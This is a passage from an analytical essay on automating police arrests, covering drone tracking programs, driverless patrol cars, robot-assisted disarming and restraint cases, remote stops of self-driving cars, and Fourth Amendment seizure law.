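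Police make many arrests without a warrant, and any review by a judge comes afterwards. *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) held that an officer's own assessment justifies the arrest and a short detention, but that a judge must then find probable cause for the police to keep holding the person. *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991) set the usual limit at 48 hours. At this hearing, which can be brief, the person has no right to a lawyer or to question witnesses.

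If a police department let a machine make the first decision, a judge's later review would be a poor substitute for judgment at the time of the arrest. A person can spend up to two days in a cell before the review. The judge sees only a written account, and if the machine that made the mistake also wrote the account, the mistake will probably be in it. Most importantly, the review covers only people the police still hold. Green's detention ended at the roadside, so no judge had to review it within 48 hours. Her only remedy was to sue, and about five years passed after the stop before a court ruled that a jury could hear her claim.

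Machines may be more useful for reviewing police stops than for making arrests. *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* describes a project that converts audio from New York officers' body cameras into text and uses machine learning to look for patterns in what the officers said. One aim is to examine whether the police follow the rules for stops that require reasonable suspicion. Such software could review far more stops than lawyers could, including those that never reach a court. But a transcript of what an officer said doesn't record what the officer saw. A robot would leave a fuller record of what its sensors picked up, which Reid counts among the advantages of using one.

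### Discretion and full enforcement

Both arrest statutes contain the word "may", so an officer with probable cause can instead give a warning, wait for a better moment or let the person go. American law depends heavily on this discretion because the power to arrest is so broad. In *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001), a Texas officer had handcuffed a mother and taken her to jail because she and her children were not wearing seat belts, an offense with a maximum fine of $50. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the arrest did not violate the Fourth Amendment. A machine that made every lawful arrest would jail people for seat belt violations every day.

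Taking the choice away from officers is appealing because they often make it badly. Reid lists an officer who lets a drunk driver go because she is attractive, one who stops a driver because of his skin color, and one who watches a neighbor he dislikes until the neighbor breaks some rule. A machine has no personal dislikes, and if it applies the same threshold to everyone, it will not single out the neighbor in this way.

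But a machine that treats everyone it detects alike will still enforce the law mainly against the poor if a department sends it mainly to poor neighborhoods. Isaacs and colleagues name such disparities in deployment as a risk. Reid adds that programmers build their own value judgments into an algorithm. If those judgments are biased, they affect people wherever the department uses the algorithm, not only the people a single officer meets.

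The other objection is that nobody meant these laws to be enforced every time. The Supreme Court came close to saying so in *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005). Under a Colorado statute, officers "shall" arrest people who violate restraining orders, but the Court held that officers still had discretion, because of the long American tradition of leaving such choices to the police. The facts of the case count against discretion, though, because it also leaves the police free to ignore someone who badly needs an arrest made. Jessica Gonzales had repeatedly asked the police to enforce an order against her estranged husband, who had taken their three daughters. The police did not act, and he killed the girls.

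For minor offenses, enforcement has been limited as much by practical constraints as by law. Joh points out that the paperwork for an arrest can take an officer several hours, which influences whether the officer makes one. Limited staff and hostile neighbors also restrain the police. Automation weakens all of these restraints, and it has started with the enforcement of minor rules. Isaacs and colleagues mention a Chinese robot that identifies traffic violations, robots that Singapore's police used against smoking in prohibited areas, and others that enforced a pandemic curfew in Tunisia. Joh expects the public to object if police can enforce every traffic law against every driver. She expects some police to object too, because they use minor violations as a pretext to look for guns and drugs.

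One reply is that if a law is intolerable when police enforce it fully, the law is at fault. Reid thinks that robot officers might force legislators to cut back the many arcane and minor offenses. That would be a benefit, but the arrests would begin before the legislators acted. Officers also use discretion for reasons that don't imply the offense should be legal. They may let a minor offender go in return for information about a serious one, or put off an arrest because the suspect's children are in the room.

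A department could program some leniency, for instance by having the machine issue a warning for a first offense. Whoever writes the policy would then make the choice instead of the officer on the street, and courts and voters could at least examine the written policy. But a policy cannot cover circumstances nobody anticipated, so the machine would have to refer those cases to someone with the authority to refuse the arrest.

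## Pursuit by drone and driverless patrol car

Police who have grounds to stop someone often have to catch the person first, and pursuit is the step in an arrest that machines have come closest to doing alone. A drone can already follow a car without anyone steering the drone, but Miami-Dade's driverless patrol car cannot pull a car over. The drone has the easier job because it flies above traffic, while the patrol car has to drive through it. The law has little to do with the difference, because in the United States a chase alone is generally not a seizure and needs no grounds.

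### A drone's flight from the call to the handover

In a drone-as-first-responder program, drones wait in fixed docks, often on the roofs of public buildings, and fly to emergency calls, usually arriving before officers. Flock Safety, which makes license plate readers, sells such a system under the name Aerodome. The table follows one flight after a caller reports that a robber has driven away in a gray sedan. The table is based mostly on Flock's marketing, which shows the product at its best.

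| Step | What runs by itself | What needs a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Data from the call reach the pilot's screen | The pilot judges whether the call is worth a flight |
| Launch | The drone leaves its dock | The pilot clicks a button |
| Route | The drone flies to the location of the call | The pilot supervises the flight |
| Arrival | The drone streams video | The pilot finds the right gray sedan |
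| Following | The drone keeps the chosen car in view | The pilot confirms the plate and directs officers |
| Handover | The drone keeps filming | Officers stop the car and make the arrest |

Police usually see a 911 call only after a call-taker has typed it into the dispatch system. Flock Safety (2025) announced in a press release that Aerodome pilots would receive the caller's location and a live transcript, so they could send a drone before the call ended. This saves time, but a pilot who launches mid-call may miss a correction the caller makes at the end. According to Flock Safety's *Flock Aerodome™*, plate-reader hits and gunshot sensors can also trigger a flight, so false alerts from those devices can send up a drone too.

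Drone launches described as "automatic" often still need a person to start them. In the version that Flock Safety sells to private businesses, an operator clicks one button after an alert, and the drone then flies to the location by itself. It is less clear whether police always need that click, since Flock's list of triggers for the police version includes manual launches alongside launches from calls, license plate matches and gunshots. An engineer could easily remove the click, but then no one would check whether the alert makes sense before the drone takes off.

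The pilot's most important task is to pick out the robber's car when the drone arrives. The drone has coordinates, but the robber has been driving away from them for a minute or two, and there may be several gray sedans on the road. If the pilot picks the wrong car, everything the software does afterwards will be useless, even though it is accurate.

Once the operator has chosen a vehicle, a feature called Vehicle Follow flies the drone, with the operator on the loop. Flock Safety says the drone "autonomously keeps up" while the operator confirms the plate and passes information to units on the ground. EFF found that not every Flock drone runs the company's plate reader, so on some flights the operator may have to read the plate from the video.

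Flock presents this as a way to avoid high-speed chases, because officers can stay back until they are in position. The idea is sensible because a driver who sees no police car behind him has less reason to run a red light, and officers can wait until he parks. But the drone can't help after that, because it can't make him get out of the car.

### How the software follows a car, and how it loses one

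Flock's marketing does not explain how Vehicle Follow works inside, but visual trackers generally repeat a short cycle many times a second:

1. The software finds all the cars in the newest video frame and draws a box around each.
2. It predicts where the target should be by now, based on its recent position and speed.
3. It compares each box with that prediction and with the target's stored appearance, such as its color and shape, and picks the best match.
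4. It turns the camera and moves the drone to keep that box near the center of the picture.

The cycle works well on an open road in daylight but fails when something hides the target, a problem engineers call occlusion. If the sedan drives under a bridge, the tracker can project the car's position for a few seconds at its last speed and search for it on the far side. The prediction is wrong if the driver stops or turns around under the bridge. The tracker is almost useless once the sedan enters a parking garage, because the car may leave by another exit an hour later, or the driver may leave on foot.

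After the gap, the tracker may follow a different gray sedan without anything changing on the screen. This is worse than losing the car, which the pilot would at least know about. If the pilot confirmed the plate before the bridge, officers may then stop a stranger, believing that somebody has already checked the car.

The risk of following the wrong car grows with the length of the pursuit. Suppose, for illustration, that a tracker stays with the right car through 95% of occlusions, and that each occlusion is independent. After ten occlusions, the chance that it is still following the right car is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Reading the plate again after each occlusion would correct most of these errors, but a camera pointed steeply down at a car captures mainly its roof.

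People on foot are harder to follow than cars because they are smaller and have no license plate. They can also reverse direction in a single step, take off a jacket or walk into a shop. Thermal cameras help at night by showing body heat, but a warm outline has few features to distinguish one running man from another.

The drone's range also limits a pursuit. Flock says the business version of its drone can fly for up to 45 minutes and within roughly 3.5 miles of its dock. A car driving straight away from the dock at 60 miles per hour would be out of range in three and a half minutes. A drone from another dock could take over, but it would have to find the same car again, which adds another chance of following the wrong one. Battery life becomes the limit when a suspect stays in one place, such as a house that officers have not yet surrounded.

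Finally, the drone can lose its connection to the pilot. Manufacturers commonly program drones to fly home or land when this happens, which is the safe choice for people below but ends the pursuit. A drone that kept following someone after losing contact would be fully automated for that part of the flight.

### Whether the drones lead to arrests

The published results come almost entirely from police departments and companies that sell drones. In September 2026 the police in Oceanside, California, added two drones after a pilot program that had halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). That is a large improvement if help arrived in half the time, but a smaller one if response time was measured to the arrival of a drone, which can't stop a burglar or treat a wound. A simple before-and-after comparison would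 also include the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as staffing.

Police in Orlando, Florida, flew more than 900 drone missions between October 2025 and June 2026, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026). Pilots work from the department's crime center, and the drones can follow a car automatically. The department reported that a drone was first on the scene 43% of the time and that the flights helped locate suspects. But officers also locate suspects without drones, and the department gave no figures for similar calls that no drone attended.

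DroneXL (2026), a news site that strongly favors these programs, says a drone responds in an average of 97 seconds "on the calls it reaches first" and clears about one call in five without an officer going to the scene. It gives no source for either number. The 97-second average excludes calls that officers reached first, so the average for all flights is probably longer.

The claim about cleared calls deserves more attention than the response times, because only in those calls does the drone replace an officer. The claim could be true and still have little to do with arrests. EFF cites an analysis of flights in Chula Vista, California, where the first such program began in 2018. It found that drones often went to low-risk calls about loud music, mental health or unhoused people. A drone is as good as an officer for checking whether music has stopped. But a person in a mental health crisis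 may look calm from 200 feet and still need help, and if the pilot closed the call too early, the mistake might go unnoticed.

Claims about avoided chases are even harder to check. McKinney (2026), in *Police drones helping officers track suspects and avoid dangerous pursuits*, reports on the arrest of an e-bike rider in Palm Springs, California. Police said he had broken several traffic rules and seemed to be trying to provoke a chase through downtown. A drone is an attractive option in such a case, but it avoids a pursuit only if officers would otherwise have chased the rider, and many departments already forbid chases over traffic violations. Without the drone, the police might have let him go. If so, the drone led to an additional arrest for minor offenses rather than replacing a dangerous pursuit with a safe one.

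No independent evaluation seems to have measured whether these drones lead to more arrests, prevent chases or resolve calls safely. A department could test this without much difficulty by withholding the drone from a random share of non-urgent calls and comparing arrests, injuries and repeat calls between the two groups. Withholding drones at random might be dangerous in pursuits, so researchers could instead compare similar incidents just inside and just outside a dock's range. They should also count how often the drone lost its target and how often officers stopped the wrong car, neither of which appears in the published results.

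The number of flights makes this gap more serious. Axon, which sells Tasers and drones, estimated in a 2026 shareholder letter that a first-responder drone takes off about every 30 seconds in the United States. That would be roughly a million flights a year.

### The rules of the air

For most of the short history of police drones, aviation rules have limited them more than criminal procedure has. A certified remote pilot must normally keep a drone in sight to steer it away from other aircraft. An officer at a desk can't see a drone on the other side of the city, so the officer's department needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly it "beyond visual line of sight".

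Police departments at first met the FAA's concerns by posting an observer on a roof to watch the sky. At the end of 2024, the police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received permission to fly drones without an observer. Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders* calls this the first waiver of its kind. The waiver let the drones cover a larger area with fewer people.

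In April 2025 the FAA went much further and introduced a quick waiver that public safety agencies can request by email, using standard checklists. It approved some of the first applications within two or three days. By February 2026, more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had received one. The FAA had granted only 976 waivers for such programs in the previous seven years. By the end of November 2026, the FAA's list had grown to 1,600 waivers. The number of agencies is lower, since at least one, Boulder's police department, appears twice.

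The waiver comes in two versions. About 87% of applicants fit the first, which keeps the drone at or below 200 feet or close above rooftops and other obstacles, where other aircraft rarely fly. The second allows flights up to 400 feet for agencies with electronic systems that detect approaching aircraft. Both last 48 months. The waiver can also cover flights over people and moving vehicles if the agency takes safety precautions. Without that permission, following a car through a city would be difficult.

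An agency can hold a waiver without having launched a program or even bought a drone. The FAA's *Public Aircraft Public Safety Operation CoW COA FAQ* calls the use of drones as first responders "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations". The FAA's task is to prevent collisions, so the waiver does not regulate whom police may follow with a drone or for how long. Agencies also don't have to send the FAA routine reports of their flights, so the waivers will not produce the missing evidence about results.

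The most important rule for automation is the limit on drones per pilot. The quick waiver assumes one pilot for each drone, and the FAA reviews requests for more drones per pilot case by case. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that 12 agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, could have one pilot fly up to four Skydio drones at once. The Las Vegas police and New York's state power authority already had similar permission.

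During a pursuit, a pilot responsible for four drones may be watching a house fire when one drone's tracker switches to the wrong car under a bridge. A pilot with only one drone can watch for that error. The more reliably drones fly themselves, the more of them departments will want to give each pilot, even though a drone that flies reliably may not track reliably.

Progress toward a permanent rule has been slow. In August 2025, the FAA proposed one, known as Part 108, to make drone flight beyond visual line of sight routine. The proposal drew more than 3,000 comments, and another 800 when the agency reopened the proposal for comment, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. Part of the dispute is over right of way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to a drone.

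Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the final version of the Part 108 rule on December 3, four days before the legal deadline. The review had begun on July 10, 2026. Until a final rule takes effect, police departments will continue to rely on waivers.

### Miami-Dade's driverless patrol car

Automation has advanced much less on the ground. The best-known attempt is the Police Unmanned Ground vehicle, or PUG, a converted 2022 Ford Explorer that the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office introduced on October 1, 2025. The office's *Looking Back, Moving Forward Together* describes it as having cameras with a view in every direction, license plate readers, a roof platform for launching a drone, and a station that can scan fingerprints and faces.

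The car drives using lidar (which measures distances with laser light), radar, cameras and GPS, according to Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026). Its drone is tethered to the car by a cable. It can look down on a crash or over a fence, but unlike the drones that fly from docks, it can't follow a person down the street.

The sheriff's office rates the PUG at Level 3 on the standard scale of driving automation, meaning the car can drive itself but a deputy stays inside as a safety driver. At Level 4, it could drive with nobody inside. A deputy was to ride along for the first year, and then the car would patrol on its own for about 16 hours a day, according to CBS News' *Miami-Dade authorities debut driverless police car to patrol neighborhoods*.

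Even then, the car would have a narrow job. Anthony Grubisic of the Policing Lab, the nonprofit that developed it, said in WLRN's *Nation's first autonomous police vehicle is getting ready for Miami-Dade service* that it "cannot and will not pull over a vehicle or issue tickets". It would follow predetermined routes within set speed limits and stay inside a geofence, a software boundary that the car will not cross. The sheriff's office also mentions software that adjusts patrol routes as crime patterns change. Both accounts can be true if the software only chooses among routes that people have already approved.

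The car's purpose is therefore to be seen. Sean Malinowski, who runs the Policing Lab, believes that a marked police presence can reduce crime by 20% to 30% in the places it patrols. He also calculates that the car could patrol for about 8,000 hours a year, or 22 hours a day, at roughly a third of the cost of putting an officer in a vehicle. His crime estimate is more doubtful. People may avoid committing crimes near a police car because an officer could get out and arrest them, so the effect may wear off once they know that nobody will get out. Jalopnik's *Miami's New Self-Driving Police Car Can't Actually Do Any Policing* compares the vehicle to a parked police car. The self-driving car would cost other departments about $200,000.

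A parked police car deters some people, and this one also has cameras that send live video to the command center. A trial should establish whether that is worth the money. In her essay *When the patrol car drives itself*, police captain Cardona calls the project a 12-month pilot that would measure response times, deterrence, officer safety and public trust. She also writes that the car has already "demonstrated the potential benefits" of such patrols.

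That was premature, because in January 2026 a spokeswoman for the sheriff's office said that the car was not yet active in the field and that the pilot had no end date. No results seem to have appeared since October 1, 2026, twelve months after the launch. The Policing Lab's timetable may explain why. It began with six months of community events, followed by six months to a year of tests on a closed course with a safety driver. On that schedule, the car would have finished those tests a year after its debut at the earliest, so there may be no patrol results to publish.

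Other departments are interested anyway. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* (Wardwell and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the police chief in Raleigh, North Carolina, proposed driverless cars that would follow preset downtown routes and stream video to the department's crime center. This is essentially the Miami-Dade design, and it is also meant for patrol and surveillance, not pursuit.

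Dubai's police announced something similar almost a decade earlier. In 2017 they said that small self-driving patrol vehicles, each with its own drone, would be on the streets by the end of the year. It is unclear whether driverless patrols ever became routine there.

### What a driverless car would need in order to chase

A car that keeps to a fixed route at a fixed speed avoids almost everything that makes a pursuit difficult. To chase someone, it would have to break traffic rules. American states generally let the driver of an emergency vehicle exceed the speed limit and go through red lights, as long as the driver still takes care for the safety of others. Legislators wrote those exemptions with human drivers in mind, but rewriting them would be easier than solving the other problems of driverless pursuit.

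Predicting what other people will do is harder, because a self-driving car also relies on traffic rules for that. At a green light, its software can predict that cross traffic will wait. If the car drives through a red light in pursuit of someone, the cross traffic has a green light, and the software has to work out which drivers have noticed the siren. Some of those who have will brake, and others will speed up to clear the way. The software would need a great deal of data from such situations, which developers can't collect on public roads without creating the danger they want to avoid.

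Mistakes are more dangerous at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that can stop in about 40 feet from 30 miles per hour needs about 170 feet from 60. The car's sensors can't see through a parked van, so if a child steps out from behind one 100 feet ahead, the car can stop in time from 30 miles per hour, but from 60 it can't, however quickly its computer reacts.

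The car would also have to account for danger it causes without touching anyone. A fleeing driver may speed up because a police car is behind him, and he may then hit a pedestrian. Software that measures only the police car's own collision risk would treat such a chase as safe. A drone has an advantage here because the driver may not know it is there.

Then someone has to decide when the chase is no longer worth it. The decision can be written as a comparison. The car should continue for another minute only if

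*p × b > r × h*

where *p* is the chance that this minute leads to a capture that would not otherwise happen, *b* is the harm that the capture would prevent, *r* is the chance that the minute causes a serious crash, and *h* is the harm of that crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 1 in 500 and *p* is 1 in 20. The chase is then justified only if the capture would prevent at least 4% as much harm as a serious crash would cause. That might be true of an armed robber and is hardly true of someone with an expired registration.

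If a drone is already following the car, or the police know who is driving and can go to his house the next day, the chase adds much less. With *p* at 1 in 200, the capture would have to prevent at least 40% as much harm as a crash would cause. Good drones therefore weaken the case for building a patrol car that can chase.

A computer doesn't get angry at a driver who runs, so it could do this calculation more consistently than an excited officer. But it needs estimates of *p* and *r* that change with every street, and the values of *b* and *h* are moral judgments that someone at the department has to make in advance. Also, if drivers learn that the car always ends a chase at 90 miles per hour or near a school, they have a reason to drive at 90 or head for a school.

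Leaving the decision to a remote operator solves only part of the problem. The Policing Lab plans to let an on-duty deputy take control of the PUG remotely if necessary, which should work when the car is stuck behind a delivery truck. At 60 miles per hour, however, a car travels 88 feet every second, so if the video and the operator's command together add a half-second delay, the car moves 44 feet before it responds. With that delay, an operator could sensibly order the car to abandon a chase but could not safely steer it through one.

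In most pursuits, the practical choice is to follow the suspect with a drone and keep officers out of sight until he stops. If he doesn't stop, the drone can follow him only until he leaves its range or its battery runs low. To end the chase sooner, the police have to block his way, use force or find a way to disable his car from a distance.

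## Stopping and holding a person with no officer present

A machine can stop someone by giving an order, blocking the way, pinning the person down or taking control of the car they are riding in. It can also take away a weapon, which makes it safer for officers to approach. In the two best-documented American cases, from Lubbock in 2024 and Sacramento in 2026, a person controlled the machine that confronted the suspect, and officers waited nearby to finish the arrest. Much of the difficulty comes after the stop, when somebody has to search, restrain and look after a person who may be armed, ill or unwilling.

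### Spoken orders

An order is the easiest of these methods to automate. A drone can carry a loudspeaker that broadcasts an order to stop, either live from the pilot or from a recording. An order seizes people only if they submit, so its value depends on whether people obey machines.

Laboratory experiments on whether people obey robots have had mixed results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reviews several of them. In one, people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they perceived it as more humanlike, but in several others a humanlike design made no significant difference. Volunteers given a tedious computer task protested more to a robot than to a human experimenter. In another experiment, people were less willing to comply when a robot handed out punishments. None of these volunteers risked prison by obeying,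 so the results are weak evidence of how fugitives would behave.

People also obey an officer because the officer can grab them if they don't. Someone who hears a drone shout "Stop!" may keep walking because he knows it can't hold him. Even a credible threat can fail. The men in Lubbock and Sacramento both stayed inside while armed officers surrounded the buildings, though the Sacramento man was apparently unconscious for part of that time. A machine that treats silence as refusal could use force against someone who is drugged, deaf or unable to understand the language.

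### Blocking the way

McClurg's own experiment tested whether a robot could get in a school shooter's way long enough to save lives. The participants were 150 male university students and faculty members with an average age of 23.5. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and played the shooter in a replica of Columbine High School, with five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible. Another 22 people started but did not finish, seven of them because of emotional distress.

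The simulated school had one robot on each floor. In the "aggressive" conditions, the robot raced to where its software predicted the shooter would be in five seconds. In the "passive" condition, it followed five meters behind the shooter. The experiment also varied what the robot did to distract the shooter. Each group had about 30 participants.

| Robot's approach | Distraction | Average number of victims |
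| --- | --- | --- |
| No robot | None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive | The robot's presence only | 32.1 |
| Aggressive | Siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Aggressive | Siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |
| Passive | Siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |

The most effective robot reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot, a result that remained significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. But smoke seems to account for most of that reduction. The robot's presence alone lowered the average by only about 9%, and adding a siren and lights made no significant difference. When both robots released smoke, the aggressive approach did not do significantly better than the passive one. With all the robot conditions combined, the number of victims fell by 25.5%, but that result was no longer significant after the correction. The robot therefore achieved little as an obstacle, and a smoke-releasing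 device on the ceiling might have worked nearly as well, though the experiment did not test one.

One passage of the paper says that the group without a robot came from an earlier study. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to face a robot or not, which weakens the comparison behind the 46.6%. The participants were also in no danger and had orders to keep shooting. McClurg cites earlier work in which people in this kind of simulation resembled real school shooters in how many shots they fired and how often they hit someone, but this doesn't establish that a real shooter would react to a robot as the participants did.

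The simulated robots had no sensor errors or delays, and surveillance cameras always gave them the shooter's position. McClurg acknowledges that a real shooter might learn to ignore the robot or destroy it, and that the smoke might slow people trying to escape. In the proposed design, a school alarm or emergency staff would activate the robot, which would then navigate to the shooter on its own. That is far more automation than police used in Lubbock or Sacramento, but the robot's task is only to delay the shooter until officers arrive.

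### Taking a weapon away in Sacramento

On June 18, 2026, a sheriff's deputy in Sacramento County, California, used a drone to pull a knife out of a man's hand. The man was 30 and had a history of violent offenses, and police wanted him for violating his parole. Police from nearby Folsom had tracked him to a house on Goya Parkway and asked the sheriff's office for help, according to DroneXL (2026).

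KFBK's *Deputies Use Drone With A Magnet To Disarm Suspect Hiding In Garage* (2026) reports that a suspect who had been seen with a firearm earlier that day ran inside and hid in the garage when deputies tried to arrest him. A SWAT team surrounded the house and moved the neighbors away. Negotiators called to him but got no answer.

Deputy Tom Lee then flew a small drone inside and found the man lying in a corner of the garage with a knife in one hand and the other hand hidden under his body. The camera showed that the man was breathing, but not whether he was unconscious or waiting for someone to come close. A SWAT team member suggested using a magnet. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) reports that the deputies taped one to the bottom of a drone, which Lee flew to within inches of the man. The magnet pulled the knife from his hand, and the drone carried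 it out of the building. Because the man hadn't reacted, the deputies concluded that he was not setting an ambush.

They then used a robot dog called Buster to clear debris from the garage. The man woke up, and deputies again tried to talk him into coming out. Finally they sent in a live police dog, which bit him. KOTA Radio's *California deputies use magnet-equipped drone to disarm knife-wielding sex offender* (2026) says the sheriff's video shows two heavily armed officers dragging him out of the house as he struggled. Paramedics treated him because the authorities believed he had taken a large amount of drugs. He went to a hospital and then to the county jail.

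The sheriff's office called the disarming a national first, which may well be right, but it involved very little automation. Lee steered the drone, a $999 consumer model, by hand while wearing video goggles. The robot dog moved obstacles, and a live dog and two officers physically stopped the man. DroneXL calls this a "clean, no-injury arrest", but only the officers were unhurt, and the man needed treatment for the dog bite.

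The method also depended on the man being unresponsive, since someone awake could have gripped the knife more tightly or knocked the drone out of the air. In another standoff in the same county, a man shot down a drone before deputies detained him, according to CBS News' *Suspect barricaded in Sacramento County home detained after shooting down drone*. The magnet also dealt only with the weapon the deputies could see, and the man could have been holding the gun in his other hand.

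The drone did something useful that an officer could have done only at great risk. A deputy who walked up to an armed man and saw him move might have shot him. With a drone in the garage, the worst likely result of misjudging whether he was awake was a broken drone. It is less clear that other departments should copy the method. DroneXL notes that the sheriff's office did not explain whether the pilot was following a written policy or improvising, and a less skilled pilot could easily hit the person's face.

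### Pinning a person down in Lubbock

A robot came closer to making a physical arrest in Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024. Officers had gone to a Days Inn to detain a 39-year-old man for tampering with his electronic parole monitor. He locked himself in his room and fired several shots at them, narrowly missing one officer. A police sniper then shot him, according to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024). Because he still had a gun, the officers sent in a bomb-disposal robot.

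The man threw what looked like a sheet over the robot. Its operator shook off the sheet and fired tear gas into the room. According to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*, the man crawled out through a broken window after several minutes, and the operator drove the robot on top of him and pinned him to the ground. SWAT officers then took him to an ambulance. He was treated in a hospital and booked into the county jail.

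Some coverage credited the robot with its operator's decisions, as in The Nightly's headline *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*. An officer controlled the robot, including when it drove onto the man.

The case shows that a heavy machine can hold someone down, at least until officers reach him. But this man had a gunshot wound and had just spent several minutes in tear gas, so the case doesn't show that a robot could catch and hold a healthy person who was trying to get away.

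Weight is also a crude way to restrain someone. Pressure on the chest or back can stop a person from breathing, and an operator watching through a camera can't feel how hard the machine is pressing. An officer holding someone down can feel that person struggling for air, although some officers have ignored it, with fatal results. A robot built for this would need to measure the force it applies and let go when the person is in trouble. It would also have to tell whether someone is struggling to escape or to breathe, which is difficult even for officers.

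### Commands to the suspect's own car

Police may eventually be able to stop a suspect without using a robot of their own, by ordering the suspect's internet-connected self-driving car to stop. In *Automated Seizures*, Joh considers what will happen to traffic stops when people no longer drive their cars and officers no longer chase them. She thinks the question is very important because traffic stops are the most common form of contact between American adults and the police. She observes that some people already discuss automated stops as a desirable policing tool.

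The simplest version of such a stop involves no network. Techdirt's *Should Police Have The Right To Take Control Of Self-Driving Cars?* (2015) discusses a scenario from the research organization RAND in which an officer directing traffic sees a car approaching while its occupant looks at a phone. He gestures, and the car stops by itself. Few people would object to a car that obeys an officer at an intersection. Slashdot's *When Should Cops Be Allowed To Take Control of Self-Driving Cars?* summarizes harder questions raised by the journalist Will Oremus, such as whether an officer should be able to stop the car because he suspects the passenger of a crime, and whether the passenger could override the command.

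Practical experience is limited so far, and no police force seems to have used a remote command to stop a self-driving car with a suspect in it. In San Francisco, police tried to stop a driverless Cruise car because its headlights were off, according to UC Davis School of Law's *TechCrunch Quotes Professor Joh on Police Stops of Autonomous Vehicles*. The officers had no driver to signal to, and nobody to ticket once the car stopped. For cars with human drivers, General Motors introduced a remote ignition block in 2009 that can disable a stolen vehicle.

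Much depends on who can send the command, and there are at least four possibilities.

- **An officer at the scene** could use a gesture or a handheld device. The officer can see where the car is and who is in it, but the car needs a way to recognize a real officer, or anyone in a yellow vest could stop it.
- **A remote officer** could send the command over a network. This would work across a whole city, but the officer might know only what a plate reader or a drone had reported.
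- **The manufacturer or fleet operator** could send it at the request of the police. Someone outside the police could then ask for a warrant or refuse, though a company that receives thousands of requests may approve them without much thought.
- **Software** could send it whenever a camera matches a plate to a list of wanted vehicles, so that no person approves the stop at all.

The software version would turn errors in the data directly into stops. In Roseville, dispatchers and officers caught the plate readers' many misreads before they led to a stop. If each alert had automatically stopped the car in the photograph, the police would have stopped about 1,000 vehicles by mistake, some perhaps on a highway or a railroad crossing.

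A command to the car also stops everyone inside it. A suspect may be riding with children or strangers, and none of them can step out while the car is moving. In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary traffic stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver, so passengers could challenge an unlawful stop in court, but that would not help someone who needed to reach a hospital. Passengers would also need some proof that the police had stopped the car. Roxanne Torres said she mistook officers for carjackers, and a person whose car suddenly pulls over at night has even less reason to assume the police are responsible.

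Slashdot's *Can The Police Remotely Drive Your Stolen Car Into Custody?* describes an imagined case in which the owner of a stolen self-driving car gives the police permission to take control of it. The car then drives to the nearest police station, keeping the thief locked inside until officers can make the arrest.

Of these methods, this comes closest to an arrest with no officer present, because the same machine stops, holds and transports the suspect. The owner can consent to the use of the car but not to locking up the person inside, so the police need their own grounds for that. The person inside may not be the thief, and if the hot list is out of date, the car could lock in its own owner. Anyone locked inside could also have a seizure or an asthma attack on the way.

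These stops could also become much easier to justify. Police now rely heavily on traffic violations as a reason to pull people over, and a car that obeys every traffic rule will give them few. Pearl (2022) warns that fully autonomous vehicles would let criminals break the law with a very low risk of detection. The third of her six possible responses, ordered from least to most extreme, is to require people who use such cars to give implied consent to traffic stops without suspicion. Police would then need no grounds for a stop, and technology would already have removed most of the effort of making one.

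### When a machine's stop counts as a seizure

The closest precedent for a stop by a machine is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brower v. Inyo County* (1989), the roadblock decision the Court later relied on in *Torres*. Police in California chased a man in a stolen car for about 20 miles. According to his family, they placed an unlit 18-wheel truck across both lanes behind a curve and aimed a police car's headlights at him to keep him from seeing it. He crashed into the truck and died.

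All nine justices agreed that if the family's account was true, the police had seized him, even though he had passed up earlier chances to stop. By the same reasoning, the police would seize a driver who runs into a driverless police vehicle that has parked itself across a road, as long as they put it there to stop him.

Five justices went further and held that a seizure requires "means intentionally applied". In their example, an empty police car slips its brake and pins a passerby against a wall. The passerby probably has grounds to sue, but the police have not seized him, even if he turns out to be a murderer running from them. Police do seize a person if they detain him on purpose but mistake him for someone else. It is also a seizure if an officer means only to club someone with a gun, but the gun goes off and the bullet stops that person.

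These examples help show when a robot's mistake counts as a seizure. Suppose a patrol robot pins an innocent man to a wall. If its software mistook his face for a wanted man's, the department has seized him, because it sent the robot out to detain people and it did. If a worn-out brake let the robot roll into him, the case is almost identical to the one the justices imagined. If the department sent the robot to block his path and it knocked him over instead, the example of the gun suggests that he has been seized, because the robot was meant to stop him and did, though more violently than planned.

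The other four justices agreed about the roadblock but were not sure that a seizure must always be intentional. They thought intent usually added little to an older test, which asks whether a reasonable person would have believed he was free to leave. That test suits machines better, because a man pinned under a robot knows he can't leave but can't know whether the cause was a decision, a software error or a bad brake. The evidence may be in logs that only the police and the manufacturer can read.

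A remote command that stops a suspect's car is easier to classify as a seizure. Under *Brower*, police seize a driver if they stop him by sideswiping his car, but not if they only follow him with their lights flashing. If he loses control during the chase and crashes, they still have not seized him, because they did not choose the crash as their way of stopping him. A remote command resembles the sideswipe because it works regardless of what the passenger wants. The police would therefore need lawful grounds before sending it, although they need none to start a chase.

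A seizure is unlawful only if it is unreasonable. In *Brower*, the family's case rested on the claim that police had set up the roadblock in a way likely to kill the driver. Police with excellent grounds for stopping a self-driving car could likewise break the law by halting it in the fast lane.

### What has to happen after the stop

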